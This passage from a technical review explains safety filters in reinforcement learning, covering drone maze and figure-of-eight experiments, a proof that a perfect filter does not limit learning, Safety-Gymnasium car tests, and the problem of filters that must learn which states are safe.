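The filter's drawback is clearest with the policy trained without it on 10,000 examples, which hit no walls in these 108 flights. Adding the filter therefore prevented no collisions and cut arrivals from 90 to 60. In 1,296 flights through 72 other mazes, the same kind of policy hit a wall 18 times. The filter prevented all 18 collisions but again reduced arrivals overall.

In one failure, a filter added to a policy trained without it braked the drone to a standstill before a bend. The laser readings and the waypoint then stayed the same, so the policy kept proposing the same acceleration and the filter kept reducing it to zero. The policy trained with the filter proposed a similar forward acceleration but a different sideways one. Because the ellipse links the two directions, the filter left enough forward acceleration to get the drone moving again.

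Even after training on all the data, the filter corrected about two fifths of the proposals, including many that would probably not have led to a collision. A stricter version, with settings fixed in advance for every possible proposal, was so cautious that every flight ran out of time.

These experiments test imitation along a mapped route, not exploration of unknown hazards. The filter had the wall positions from the start, and its guarantee covers only the drone's predicted motion. In a test with gusts of wind, some flights left their cells even though every acceleration satisfied the filter.

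### Learning with the filter on

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not limit how good a learner can become, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the learner faces an ordinary decision problem in which every action is safe. If the learner starts in Ω*, it never fails during training. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards also converges on this one, provided it still explores enough. The resulting policy, with the filter left on, is as good as the best policy that never fails.

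The proof rests on the definition of a perfect filter. The filter turns proposals only into safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged, so for any measure of value f,

$$\sup_{a\in A} f(\phi(s,a))=\sup_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} f(a)$$

The learner therefore has exactly the same options as an agent that knows which actions are safe and chooses the best of them.

This result is consistent with the deadlocks, because the robot of Reis and colleagues follows a fixed rule, whereas a learner that gets no reward for standing still has a reason to find actions that the filter will allow. But the theorem covers only the final result, not how long it takes to reach it. Suppose an agent starts against a wall at one end of a bridge, has to advance ten cells, and moves at random. With a filter that replaces each sideways move with standing still, the crossing takes 220 steps on average. With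 a filter that replaces each sideways move with a step back, which is also perfect by the definition, it takes about 177,000.

The theorem also requires the chance of failure to be exactly zero. On the earlier bridge, which is three cells wide and has occasional sideways pushes, even a careful agent has a small risk of falling. A perfect filter keeps the agent off this bridge because two pushes in a row can always throw it off. If the bridge is five cells wide, the filter lets the agent cross, since an agent that steps inwards whenever it is off centre always ends its step in the middle three cells. Learning under the filter loses nothing compared with the best policy that never fails, but on the narrower bridge that policy never steps onto the bridge at all.

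Oh and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium. In one task the car drove to a goal among four fixed pillars, and in the other it circled at speed inside a square wall. With a rollout-based filter that used stopping as its safe end state, the car had no violations in either task over five training runs. With a value-based filter, errors in the neural network led to some violations, but fewer than with CPO or an SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. Both filtered learners earned at least as much reward as CPO and the SAC agent. In the circling task, the rollout filter gave the highest reward and the fastest learning, probably because it had many dangerous actions to remove when the car drove fast near a wall.

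The count of zero violations does not include the training and tuning needed to build the filters. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy and the safety values for two million steps in the simulator, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 steps for each task. The rollout filter also used the simulator to look up to 100 steps ahead. They chose the value filter's threshold by trying several and comparing rewards and violations. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on hardware the trials could cause the damage the filter is meant to prevent. The maps also had no corridors.

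In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested a filter on a harder task. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so tracking it well repeatedly brought the drone to the limit. They filtered the actions during training, subtracted a penalty from the reward proportional to the squared size of each correction, and started every episode from a state the filter could certify as safe.

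With all three changes, the drone violated a constraint on 0.22% of training steps, compared with 83% for ordinary training. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the filter's constraints so that it could always find an action. The final policy scored 214 out of 250 with the filter on, compared with 200 for an ordinary policy with the filter added afterwards. Its commands also changed less than half as sharply, which suggests less chattering, where the learner repeatedly pushes at a limit and the filter corrects it in rapid alternation. Learning took fewer steps, but each step took about five times as long to compute.

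The drone's policy came to depend on the filter, and its score fell from 214 to 31 when the filter was removed. Making the correction penalty ten times as large prevented this drop and only slightly reduced the reward with the filter on. All the policies still violated constraints without the filter, so a designer who trains with one should expect to keep it.

On a real drone, policies trained this way in simulation scored up to 20% more than an ordinary policy trained without a penalty for violations, but only about 1% more than an ordinary policy trained with one. For these flights, the filter needed a limit on its model's error. The researchers discounted outliers when they chose it, so the largest measured error was about 2.5 times the limit. A filter that allowed for the outliers would have left the drone less room.

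### When the filter has to learn the safe set

An explorer of unknown terrain does not have a perfect filter. Curi and colleagues study the setting closest to this one. Their filter allows an action only if the backup policy would keep the expected cost low under every model of the dynamics that fits the data so far. As data accumulates, fewer models fit, so the filter can allow more actions. The agent violated no constraints in either of their two tasks.

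Both tasks had a limit on only one side, like a cliff, so the agent could always move away from it. The filter's first model came from ten episodes of random actions. Curi and colleagues note that random actions happened to be safe from the starting states they used. Random actions would almost certainly be unsafe on a narrow bridge.

Oh and colleagues' theorem applies only if the environment, including the filter, stays the same, so it does not cover a filter that changes as it learns. But if the filter eventually settles on a set smaller than Ω* in which the agent can stay safe forever, the same proof shows that the agent can learn to do as well as the best policy within that set. How much the agent loses by being confined to the smaller set depends on the layout. In an open field, a filter that is too cautious by one cell puts only a few cells around the pit off limits. On a bridge three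 cells wide with reliable moves, the agent can still cross along the centre line. On a bridge one or two cells wide, the filter blocks the whole bridge, and the agent cannot reach anything on the far side.

If a safety filter wrongly treats a bridge as unsafe, more data may not correct the error. The agent needs measurements from on or near the bridge to learn that it is safe, and the filter keeps the agent away. SafeMDP stops at the entrance to a narrow corridor for the same reason. A filter that is too permissive will let the agent onto the bridge, but may also let it fall.
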